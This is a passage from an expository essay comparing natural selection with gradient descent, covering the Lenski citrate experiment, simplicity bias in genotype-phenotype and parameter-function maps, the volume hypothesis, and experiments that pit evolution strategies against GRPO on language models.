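Researchers can rerun evolution with bacteria. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain, and researchers have transferred them to fresh flasks every day since. The flasks contain a limited supply of glucose for food, along with citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples that it can later revive.

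All twelve populations changed in many of the same ways, such as growing faster on glucose and evolving larger cells. But after about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and its numbers rose sharply. None of the other eleven had done so by then, although billions of mutations had occurred in each.

The population might have had a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened to any of the twelve at any time, or earlier changes in its history might have made an ordinary mutation newly useful. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* (2008) by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If the mutation was simply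 rare, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce it.

The team found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them again, but rarely. Some change had made the ability easier to evolve by about generation 20,000, more than 10,000 generations before it appeared. In 2012, Blount and others traced the ability itself to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The bacteria already had a gene for taking in citrate, which normally works only without oxygen, and the duplication put a copy next to a switch that is active when oxygen is present.

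This is direct evidence that success can depend on an earlier accident. Twelve local searches began at the same point on the same landscape, and only one found citrate, the much better food supply. An observer who lived off citrate and knew of only that flask might easily think the discovery was inevitable.

But the rarity depended on how Lenski ran the experiment. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich reported in 2016 that *E. coli* could evolve the ability to use citrate in fewer than a hundred generations when it had little or no other food, and they obtained 46 separate mutants. Selection in Lenski's flasks mainly rewarded better use of glucose, so a weak ability to use citrate brought much less benefit there than it did when citrate was almost the only food.

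The comparison is encouraging for AI engineers. According to Shulman and Bostrom, natural selection often failed to reward intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take longer to mature, and an animal likely to die young gains little from learning. Engineers who reward problem-solving directly might easily find what evolution found only indirectly. But the bacteria already had the gene they needed and only had to switch it on in new conditions, and the step from a clever animal to a human may have required much more.

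### From clever animals to technology

Evolution has produced clever animals several times but, as far as anyone knows, human-level intelligence only once. Shulman lists three possible explanations, and the evidence from convergent evolution fits all of them. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to reach from a wormlike ancestor. There may be a hard step between the abilities of crows, octopuses and chimpanzees and those of humans. Or the ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and we descend from it because observers arise only on planets where such an ancestor evolved.

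The lack of other technological species on Earth is weaker evidence than it seems that such species are hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that people have driven many other animals to extinction and taken over the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, then nearly every such species will be the only one on its planet, even where they evolve easily.

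This cannot explain why no technological species appeared before us. Watson sees no fundamental reason why one could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, which is partly why he counts humans as a hard step. Suppose that such a species had a steady chance of appearing once the air had enough oxygen, about 400 million years ago, and that the average wait was 40 million years. The chance of waiting the full 400 million would be e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. But perhaps only large-brained animals with hands, trunks or beaks had a real chance. If these became common only in the last few tens of millions of years, the wait was short and needs no special explanation.

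Mills and colleagues doubt that the final step was hard. They point out that tool use, problem-solving, social learning and communication all appear in other animals, so humans seem to differ mainly in degree. On their view, several related species might have developed human-like intelligence before one of them displaced the rest. This is possible, but Neanderthals would be weak evidence that such intelligence can evolve independently, because they shared nearly all of our evolutionary history and whatever luck it involved. Even if each of these abilities is common, the combination needed for human-like intelligence could still be rare.

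Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue that symbolic language was the difficult part, and compare it to the origin of the genetic code. A code and the machinery that interprets it are useless without each other, so both must become established together. Likewise, a new symbol helps only if listeners understand it, and the ability to understand symbols helps only if someone uses them. They argue that evolution can pass such a point only along a narrow path, that small disturbances can push it off this path, and that simple local search will not generally find it. If they are right, the fitness landscape is smooth up to the intelligence of crows and chimpanzees, and very difficult to search beyond that.

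They present this as a conjecture, and some intermediate stages seem possible. Many animals already make calls that others of their species understand, so speakers and listeners existed before the first symbols. Still, they describe the kind of single, recent obstacle that the rest of the evidence cannot rule out. The known cases of convergent evolution stop short of human abilities. The timetable leaves room for one hard step since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, and we cannot use it to determine whether that step had a chance of one in ten or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

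Such an obstacle would matter less for a neural network trained on human writing, because people have already produced the language it learns from. Gradient descent could then succeed even if evolution had been extremely lucky. But its success would not show that a blind search can find general intelligence unaided, since the network would have learned from people, whose intelligence evolution had already produced.

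## Why some solutions are easy for any local search to reach

Crows, octopuses and apes evolved similar abilities separately, so something probably made those abilities easy to find. One explanation, which could also apply to gradient descent, is that some results can be produced in far more ways than others. Mutation changes genomes and training changes weights, but selection and training score only what the genomes or weights produce. Many different genomes or sets of weights produce the same result, and a search with no foresight will usually come across the results with far more of them first.

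Two dice can fall in 36 ways. Six of these add up to seven and only one adds up to two, so a total of seven is six times as common as a total of two. Genomes and networks also have more ways to produce some outcomes than others, and the ratio can exceed a billion to one.

### Genotypes and phenotypes

An organism's genotype is its genetic information, and its phenotype is its set of traits. The genotype–phenotype map is the rule that connects them. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, is a convenient example because a computer can work out its map. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, and it folds into a shape as some of the units pair up. In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) worked through every chain of 20 units. These chains, about 1.1 trillion in all, fold into only 11,219 shapes, and most of the chains fold into a small minority of those shapes.

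Many mutations therefore leave the shape unchanged, and biologists call these neutral. As a population drifts between genotypes that share a shape, it comes within one mutation of different new shapes.

Schaper and Louis calculated how long a population takes to find a new phenotype. Suppose that N individuals each have a genome of L letters, and that each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. About NLμ mutants then appear in each generation. If a fraction φ of mutations produce a particular phenotype, the average wait for it is roughly

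1 / (NLμφ) generations

With ten mutants per generation, a form that arises from one mutation in 1,000 first appears after about 100 generations, while a form that arises from one in a billion takes about 100 million. The rarer form may be much fitter, but selection cannot favour it until it exists. By then, the more common form has probably taken over, and the environment may have changed many times. In a large population whose members nearly all share one genotype, the wait is longer because the same mutants keep recurring, but it is still inversely proportional to φ.

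Schaper and Louis call this effect the "arrival of the frequent", and they showed it in a simulated population of 1,000 RNA molecules. Two new shapes were fitter than the starting shape. About 6.7 per cent of mutations led to one of them and 0.15 per cent to the other, and no single mutation led from one to the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was far fitter. In a longer simulation, the most frequent shapes appeared within about 1,000 generations, but after two billion generations more than 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could have produced had still not appeared.

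A local search can therefore miss a high peak even when an uphill step leads towards it, because few of the available steps go that way. What a search finds also depends on where it starts. In the longer simulation, 2,580 of the 11,219 shapes were more than one mutation away from every genotype in the starting set, and some of these were common in the map as a whole.

### Why simple forms are common

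A monkey typing at random on a typewriter would have to hit a million correct keys in a row to produce the digits 01 repeated half a million times. If a computer ran whatever the monkey typed as a program, the monkey would only need to type a short instruction to repeat 01. Random programs therefore produce regular patterns much more often than random typing does.

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues applied this idea to evolution in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (2022). A genome is more like a set of instructions than a picture of the finished organism. A cluster of proteins made from identical parts, all joined in the same way, needs fewer instructions than one with a different part in every position. Random mutation should therefore produce symmetrical clusters more often than asymmetrical ones, even before selection has any effect.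 Johnston and colleagues found the expected bias towards simple forms in protein clusters, RNA shapes and a model of how genes regulate one another.

Theorists express this bias as an upper limit on how common a form can be:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

Here P(x) is the probability that a random genotype produces the form x, and K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. No general method can calculate K(x) exactly, so researchers estimate it, for example by measuring how much a file-compression program shrinks a description of x.

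If a is 1 and b is 0, a form that takes 10 bits to describe has a probability of at most about one in 1,000, and a form that takes 30 bits has a probability of at most about one in a billion. If mutations produce forms about as often as random genotypes do, which is roughly true of RNA, a population that could find the 10-bit form in as few as 100 generations would need at least 100 million to find the 30-bit form. The formula sets only an upper limit on probability, so complex forms must be rare, but simple forms may be rare too.

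### From weights to functions

Neural networks have a corresponding parameter–function map. The parameters are mainly the weights, and the function is the network's output for every possible input. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that random weights are far more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones. They also found that two variants of gradient descent reached particular functions about as often as random sampling did.

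This bias could explain why gradient descent usually finds networks that generalise, meaning that they also do well on new examples. This has long been a puzzle because modern networks often have more weights than training examples, and can even memorise examples with random labels. Gradient descent could therefore find a network that fits the training data and fails on everything else. It may itself tend towards solutions that generalise. Alternatively, according to the volume hypothesis, these solutions may take up most of the space of weights that fit the training data, in which case almost any method would find them.

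In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested how closely gradient descent resembles random sampling. They trained a network a million times, from different random weights each time, to tell even numbers from odd ones using the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits. After each run they recorded how the network labelled the same 100 new images, then counted how often each labelling appeared. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings, and a network of this size could fit the training data while producing any of them.

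They compared these counts with an estimate of what random sampling would produce if they kept only the networks that fit all 10,000 training images. Sampling networks directly would have taken far too long, so they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when their layers are infinitely wide.

The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the total probability in both the trained networks and the random samples. The trained networks mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for the random samples. If all the labellings had been equally likely, more than half of the networks would have made between 47 and 53 errors. Mingard and colleagues found similar, though sometimes looser, agreement with other versions of gradient descent, other kinds of network, and data that included pictures of clothes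 and film reviews. They concluded that networks generalise mostly because of the map, and that the training method makes smaller adjustments.

### Networks trained without gradients

If the map from parameters to functions is the main reason networks generalise, they should also generalise when trained without gradient descent. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier with eleven gradient-based methods and two gradient-free ones. All thirteen produced networks that generalised far better than a simple linear model.

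In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) trained networks with several gradient-free methods. One of them, Guess and Check, draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. Such methods are practical only for small training sets, where the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by gradient descent.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein argued that this comparison had put gradient descent at a disadvantage. Chiang and colleagues had used unusually large starting weights, drawn from between −1 and 1. Once a network that starts this way classifies its training examples correctly, its error is so low that the slope is almost zero and training effectively stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images to distinguish 0 from 7. With the large starting weights,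 gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent on new images and Guess and Check 82.8 per cent. With standard starting weights, gradient descent rose to 96.3 per cent, while Guess and Check hardly changed.

They also found that adding more units to each layer improved the results of gradient descent but not of random sampling. So in these experiments, gradient descent had a useful bias that the map could not explain. But the training set had only sixteen images, and many poor solutions can fit so few examples.

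### Newer tests of the volume hypothesis

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that the answer can depend on a network's shape. They studied a simplified problem in which a network must reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries. The true table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, as in a multiplication table.

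For some types of network, Guess and Check gets worse as the layers get wider, until it does no better than chance. The entries in a very wide random network's table are almost independent, so matching the measurements gives almost no information about the rest of the table. Earlier work had proved that gradient descent can still recover the table in one such case when it starts from very small weights. Together, these results gave the first formal proof that Guess and Check can do worse than gradient descent.

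Adding layers has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices comes to resemble a multiplication table, so Guess and Check approaches perfect results as a suitably scaled network becomes deeper. The proof assumes that the true table also has this form, so depth helps because the solutions that the map makes common happen to be the right ones.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more general result in favour of the volume hypothesis. Their networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. If a small network can solve the problem, so can a large network that contains a copy of it and gives every other unit a bias negative enough to keep its output at zero. The weights leading out of those other units can then take any value, because the network multiplies them by zero. One small solution therefore corresponds to an enormous volume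 of large ones, while a solution that needs every unit leaves the weights far less freedom.

If the small network has width w and depth d and the large one has width W and depth D, the chance of an error on new data after n training examples is at most roughly wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a small network 10 units wide and 3 layers deep, inside one 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep, wdWD is 300,000, compared with about nine million weights in the large network. A similar guarantee holds even if some of the training labels are wrong. But this bound grows with W, so for a fixed number of examples it guarantees nothing about a sufficiently wide network, and to that extent it is consistent with the result of Alexander and colleagues.

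Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, 2026) suspected that earlier experiments disagreed because their training sets differed in size. They studied networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, and estimated how many of the weight settings that fit the training data reach each level of accuracy on new images. They used an algorithm from physics that moves through the possible settings and avoids accuracy levels it has already visited often, so it reaches rare settings that ordinary sampling would miss.

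For the simplest of the three networks, the table compares the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data with the average accuracy of gradient descent.

| Images | Training set size | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
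| Clothes | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothes | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothes | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

More data usually narrowed the gap but never closed it. One exception was a deeper network trained on digits, whose gap grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600. Pakman and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Yang and others that used larger training sets. In many of its examples, typical solutions did as well as or better than those found by carefully tuned gradient descent, although in one case this stopped being true once the network was wide enough.

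Data probably helps random sampling by ruling out bad solutions. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) discusses experiments that trained networks on a normal data set plus some deliberately mislabelled examples. These networks fit the normal data but generalised poorly, and they occupied much smaller volumes than ordinary solutions. A large volume is a reason to expect a search to find a solution, but as the paper's title suggests, solutions with small volumes can also generalise well.

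The evidence indicates that the map strongly favours some functions and that gradient descent adds a bias of its own, which matters most when data is scarce or, in some cases, when networks are wide. Few of these experiments used anything larger than a small image classifier. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect the eventual theory to centre on how training proceeds, and describe current understanding as primitive.

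Volume also plays a different part in the two searches. In the network experiments, it helps to explain which solution a search finds, given that it finds one, whereas in the RNA simulations, frequency determined whether a form appeared at all. Guess and Check is impractical because the number of guesses rises so quickly with the number of examples, and Peleg and Hein used no more than 32. Gradient descent follows the slope, so it reaches solutions that random sampling would never find in practice. Even if general intelligence takes up only a tiny part of a network's solution space, gradient descent might therefore still reach it.

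### Selection for selectability

Evolution can also change the map as it searches. Genes control how an organism develops, so a genetic change can alter which traits future mutations are likely to affect. Some writers propose that evolution selects for selectability, meaning that it favours genomes whose random mutations tend to produce useful variation. Biologists usually call a similar idea the evolution of evolvability.

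Suppose the seeds on an island alternate between large and small, and birds need deep beaks and strong jaws to eat the large ones. In one lineage, a single common mutation changes both traits together. In another, each trait needs its own rare mutation. The first lineage adapts sooner after every change, say by 500 generations. If the seeds change every 10,000 generations and poorly adapted birds leave 2 per cent fewer offspring, the first lineage's average advantage is 0.02 × 500 / 10,000, or 0.1 per cent.

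Selection has little effect on an advantage this small, because chance outweighs fitness differences below about 1/(2N), where N is the population size. That threshold is 0.05 per cent in a population of 1,000 and 0.5 per cent in a population of 100. In sexual species, mating also separates a gene that improves future variation from the useful variants it helped to produce. Critics therefore doubt that selection for selectability is a major force. They think genes that make later adaptation easier usually spread because they are immediately useful, or by chance because they do no harm. For example, a spare copy of a gene may do almost no harm and later take on a new role.

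Something similar may happen in networks. Biologists use the equation Δz = Gβ to predict how a population's average traits will change. Here β is the pressure of selection on each trait, and the matrix G records how much heritable variation the traits have and how they vary together. For a small step of gradient descent, the change in a network's outputs is Δf = −ηΘg, where η is the step size and g is the slope of the error with respect to the outputs. The matrix Θ records how strongly each output responds to changes in the weights, and which outputs change together. G and Θ both limit how the system can respond to selection or error, and both can change during the search. In networks, the change in Θ is part of what researchers call feature learning.

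Equations of the same form don't show that the two processes behave alike over long periods. But if searches improve the way their settings map to outcomes, counting how many settings produce a solution at the start will underestimate what they can reach. A form that one mutation in a billion produces today may become much easier to find once evolution has built the right developmental system. General intelligence could then be an attractor even if it is extremely rare among random genomes and random networks.

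### Whether general intelligence is simple in this sense

These results explain why evolution and gradient descent might both tend to find simple solutions. Soares's argument depends on general intelligence being one of them, but nobody has measured its description length or how many settings produce it. The experiments involved short RNA chains, protein clusters and small networks. Even if general intelligence has a short description, few settings might produce it, because the formula gives only an upper limit on that number.

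A short description can also be useless to a system with limited time. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list shuffles it at random until it happens to be in order. This works eventually, but sorting a long list this way would take longer than the age of the universe. A standard network performs a fixed number of steps each time it runs, so it cannot use such a program. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues from this that networks may solve problems with large collections of rules of thumb, even when a procedure that searches through possible plans would have a shorter description. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, it holds that the genome's small size makes evolution favour short descriptions more strongly than gradient descent does.

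Readers who replied to the essay disagreed about both claims. One argued that simple behaviours take up more of the weight space, so gradient descent will tend to find them even though it never measures description length. The essay's author answered with a counterexample, a network consisting of a single square matrix. Some simple behaviours in this network can be produced by more weight settings than others, but almost all random matrices have no such simple structure, so the pressure towards short descriptions is negligible. The counterexample shows that a bias towards simplicity depends on the network's design, so general arguments about large solution spaces cannot establish it. Another reader thought the essay exaggerated the importance of the genome's small size.

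Evolution and gradient descent may also favour different kinds of simplicity. The map from genomes to protein clusters favours repeated parts. Mingard and colleagues measured complexity by how often a slight change to an image changes the network's answer, and found that functions whose answers rarely changed were more common. Translating between two programming languages changes the length of a shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits. That number hardly matters for very long descriptions, but in the formula above, with a equal to 1, each extra bit halves the ceiling. A difference of 30 bits could therefore make the same behaviour a billion times rarer under one map than under the other.

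Crows, elephants and octopuses evolved intelligence separately, but the genes they share may bias all their genotype-phenotype maps towards brains that learn. Their separate evolution is therefore weaker evidence about neural networks, which have a different map.

The same counting applies to goals. In the earlier toy landscape, the system's goal stayed where it started because the error did not depend on it. In a real network, the map may send far more settings to some goals that fit the training data than to others, so training runs from scattered starting points could still end with similar goals, whether or not the engineers intended them.

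## How selection and gradient descent take their steps, and what each finds

What a search finds depends on how it moves, as well as on how many settings produce each solution. The fourth premise of the attractor argument treats gradient descent and natural selection as the same sort of search, although only gradient descent calculates a slope before each step. A few lines of algebra support this premise for very small steps, but results from experiments that train networks both ways are more mixed.

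### Selection as a gradient step

Suppose that a genome is a list of numbers x with fitness f(x). A parent produces a mutant x + δ, where δ is a list of small random changes, one for each number. The changes are independent, are as likely to be positive as negative, and each have variance σ². The mutant replaces its parent with probability S, which rises with the difference in fitness between them. On average, one birth changes the genome by

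E[δ × S(f(x + δ) − f(x))]

Because δ is small, the difference in fitness is roughly δ·∇f. Here ∇f is the gradient, which lists how steeply fitness rises with each number, and the dot means that we multiply each change by its slope and add up the results. For small differences, S is close to a straight line, S(0) + S′(0)(δ·∇f). S(0) is the chance that a mutant with no advantage takes over, and S′(0) is how fast that chance rises as the advantage grows. The average change becomes

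S(0)E[δ] + S′(0)E[δ(δ·∇f)] ≈ S′(0)σ²∇f

The part containing S(0) averages zero because positive and negative mutations cancel out. In the other part, products of two different mutations average zero, and the square of each mutation averages σ². This leaves the gradient multiplied by S′(0)σ², so on average selection takes the same step as gradient ascent with that step size.

For example, if ∇f = (3, 1), fitness rises three times as steeply with the first number as with the second. With σ = 0.01, S(0) = 1/2 and S′(0) = 1/4, the average step is (0.000075, 0.000025). A typical mutation changes each number by about 0.01, which is more than a hundred times the average step. Nearly half of all harmful mutations still take over. The uphill trend in the first number takes about 9,000 births to match the accumulated random wandering.

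Computer scientists have related results for evolutionary algorithms, programs that search by mutation and selection. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) showed that one class of these algorithms is formally equivalent, in certain settings, to stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent, which works from small batches of examples.

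### Objections to the equivalence

Critics of the derivation point out that it matches only the average step, and that the noise around the average is different. Suppose every training example that pushes one of a network's weights up also pushes a second weight up. A small batch may exaggerate the push or even reverse it, but it always moves the two weights in the same direction. In the derivation, mutations to different numbers are independent, so the random part of a step moves two numbers in the same direction no more often than in opposite directions.

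Selection and gradient descent also differ in how far they move on steep slopes. Plain gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size the engineer chooses, however steep the slope is. In the model of selection, S is a probability, so it cannot exceed one and must level off when fitness differences are large. The population therefore moves less far on steep ground than the formula predicts.

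A more basic objection is that the algebra was almost bound to give this result. If mutations favour no direction and are too small for the landscape's curvature to matter, only the slope can set the average direction of change. Almost any method that tries small random changes and is more likely to keep the better ones will therefore follow the gradient on average. Engineers still choose carefully among the many training methods that follow the gradient, because some are much faster than others and different methods can reach solutions with different properties.

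Defenders of the derivation reply that real mutations are often correlated too, so a more realistic model would have some of the missing structure. They add that popular training methods such as Adam already adjust their step sizes based on past gradients, and people still class them as gradient methods. They concede that they haven't matched the noise, but think this matters little for broad lessons, such as the lesson that selecting for a result need not produce a system that wants it. They also accept that direct evidence about networks will easily outweigh the analogy for more specific predictions.

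The attractor argument needs more than the broad lesson because it is a claim about where a search ends up after millions of steps. Two searches with the same average step can still end up in different places if noise carries them to different sides of a ridge. So although the algebra makes it reasonable to expect both methods to climb the same gentle slope, it doesn't establish that they will reach the same peak.

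### Populations do not climb straight uphill

Real populations also depart systematically from the gradient, because selection can act only on differences that already exist among their members. The biologist Russell Lande introduced the equation Δz = Gβ in a 1979 study of brain and body size. Here β corresponds to the gradient, and multiplying it by G, the matrix of heritable variation, gives Δz, the change in average traits.

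Suppose that selection favours two traits equally, so that β = (1, 1), but the first has a hundred times as much heritable variation. If the traits vary independently, G has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the population moves by

Δz = (1 × 1, 0.01 × 1) = (1, 0.01)

If we plot the first trait from west to east and the second from south to north, the steepest way up is north-east, but the population moves less than one degree north of due east.

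When traits vary together, a population can move against selection in one of them. Suppose body size and brain size each have a variance of 1, and their covariance, which measures how closely they vary together, is 0.9. If selection favours larger bodies and, half as strongly, smaller brains, then β = (1, −0.5). The change in body and brain size is (1 − 0.45, 0.9 − 0.5), or (0.55, 0.4). Brains grow although selection favours smaller ones, because animals with large bodies also tend to have large brains.

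G does not move the peaks of the landscape. If there is only one peak and the population keeps some variation in every direction, the population should still reach it, but by a longer route. If there are several peaks, G can determine which one the population climbs.

Engineers alter the direction of gradient descent in a similar way. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes natural selection and many learning algorithms with a single formula:

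Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here f is the push from the slope, M scales that push, possibly by different amounts in different directions, b covers other influences such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. In a population, Lande's G serves as M. In plain gradient descent, M is the same step size in every direction, while Adam gives each weight its own step size. The formula is useful for comparing methods, but M, b and ξ can differ so much that two searches that both fit it may still end in very different places.

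Several other features of natural selection have no close equivalent in an ordinary training run:

- **Drift.** In a small population, chance can outweigh selection.
- **Recombination.** Without sex, useful mutations in different lineages compete, and usually only one lineage wins. Sex lets mutations from different lineages combine, so each can spread or disappear largely on its own merits. This brings a large population closer to the gradient model.
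- **Speciation.** A population can split and climb several peaks at once, whereas a training run follows a single setting of the weights.
- **Changing landscapes.** When prey become faster, the best design for a predator changes. The nearest equivalent in AI is self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself.

At high mutation rates, a population on a low, broad peak can displace one on a higher, narrower peak, because more of its mutated offspring still function. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". The derivation leaves out this effect because it applies only to mutations too small to reach the edge of the peak.

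### Training language models by trial and error

Engineers can use evolution strategies (ES) to compare selection with gradient descent on the same network. In each round, they make copies of the network, add random noise to every weight in each copy, and score the copies on a task. They then move the original weights towards the copies that scored well and away from those that scored badly, without having to calculate a gradient.

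The random changes must be small for this to approximate gradient descent, and they must be smaller in larger networks. Adding noise of typical size σ to each of d weights moves the network a distance of about σ√d. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that, for a broad class of score functions, the average ES update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, finer features of the landscape can also affect the update. If it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit on some perfectly smooth landscapes.

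*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) compares ES with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used gradient method, for training Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba language model with about four billion weights. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient steps make the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model trained on one task at a time, with 200 training questions per task.

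| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 rounds | ES, 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number puzzles | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

ES and GRPO reached similar scores, but ES changed the weights much more. Hoy and colleagues also trained the model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of ES for each. They measured how far the weights had moved by taking the square root of the sum of the squared changes. ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did.

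Most of this movement was a random walk. Suppose that a change in some direction has no effect on the score. ES still moves a little in that direction every round, because it averages only a limited number of noisy copies. With N copies and a step size of α, each of these accidental moves has a variance of α²/N. The variances add up over T rounds and d directions, so the expected squared distance is

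α²dT/N

Hoy and colleagues used a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies. For four billion weights and 100 rounds, the formula gives a distance of 0.00075 × √(4 × 10⁹ × 100/30), or about 86.6. They measured 87.28, and the later measurements fit just as well.

| Tasks learned | ES rounds | ES distance, predicted | ES distance, measured | GRPO distance, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
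| 2 | 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The formula doesn't depend on the task, so ES should have moved the weights about as far if the scores had been random numbers, without learning anything. Hoy and colleagues also derived the fraction of each step's squared length that lies along the gradient on a simple sloping landscape. With 30 copies and four billion weights, that fraction is at most about eight parts in a billion. As with the mutating genome, the useful movement was therefore tiny compared with the random movement, but it was still enough to match GRPO.

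The two methods' changes were also almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0001 (identical directions would give 1, and a right angle 0). Hoy and colleagues think the random walk explains this, since it adds a lot of movement unrelated to GRPO's. But if ES had made GRPO's entire change and then wandered, the cosine would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, roughly a hundred times higher. Either ES improved the model through largely different changes, or most of GRPO's much smaller movement was irrelevant to the task as well.

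Even so, no barrier separated the two solutions. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of final weights in different proportions, such as half and half, and the mixtures did about as well as the originals or better. Mixtures of solutions from separate peaks should have done worse. Both solutions seem to lie on one broad plateau, where moving in most directions changes the score little.

### The head start from pretraining

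Both runs began from the same model, which gradient descent had already trained on an enormous amount of text. The experiment therefore compares two ways of finishing a search that gradient descent began. It doesn't test whether ES could have produced the starting model. Two searches that start on the same plateau are also much more likely to end on the same one than two that start from random weights.

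Sarkar and colleagues tested ES without this head start. They trained a small language model from random weights to predict text one character at a time, and they restricted its weights to small whole numbers, which suits ES. They tried between two and 1,048,576 altered copies per round and found that this kind of training needs large populations, whereas thirty copies had been enough to improve a pretrained model at least a thousand times as large.

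The best ES-trained version needed 3.40 bits to encode each character of new text, compared with 3.58 for a different type of network trained with gradient descent. Lower is better, but the two designs differ too much for a fair comparison of the training methods. Neither network had learned much. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that someone who knows only how often each letter follows each other letter can encode English in about 3.3 bits per character. The result shows that ES can begin to learn language from scratch, using a very large number of copies, but it doesn't show how much ES could learn.

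ES is also a poor stand-in for natural selection. It keeps a single set of weights and updates it after every round using the scores of all the copies, so no copy has descendants of its own. Every copy faces the same task, and its score doesn't depend on what the others do. Most importantly, ES alters the weights of a finished network, whereas mutations alter the genes that guide a brain's growth. When ES and GRPO reach similar scores, that is evidence that a search can work without exact gradients, but only indirect evidence about evolution.

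### Similar scores, different answers

Two models with similar scores may behave differently on individual questions. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compared ES with gradient-based reinforcement learning, which includes GRPO, on models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The researchers work at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops ES for language models. They let each model attempt a problem many times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct.

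On a test of school mathematics, reinforcement learning usually did better than ES when the model had only one attempt. ES usually matched it at two attempts and did better with more. With enough attempts, some models without extra training outperformed the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but none outperformed the versions trained with ES.

Hayes and colleagues also counted how many problems on three harder mathematics tests a model with seven billion weights became able or unable to solve after training. After ES, it could solve 84 problems that the original could not, but could no longer solve 24 that the original could. A version trained with reinforcement learning gained 52 problems and lost 106. On more than a quarter of those 106, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time.

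They suggest that this follows from what each method rewards. Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, so it can suppress rarer correct answers. ES scores many altered copies, so it favours weights that keep working when disturbed, much as survival of the flattest does in biology. But another research group trained the version that lost 106 problems, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

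Hoy and colleagues' results make it harder to say which method does less damage. After training on all four tasks, their model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with ES and risen to 78.3 with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the score rose 2.2 points with ES and fell 1.3 with GRPO. The side effects vary with the test, the model and the length of training. In all these experiments, though, two searches with the same aim and starting point produced models that differ in ways the training score doesn't measure.

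### Two networks that draw the same skull

The inner workings of a language model with billions of weights are hard to see. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws a picture. You can draw what each neuron does just as easily.

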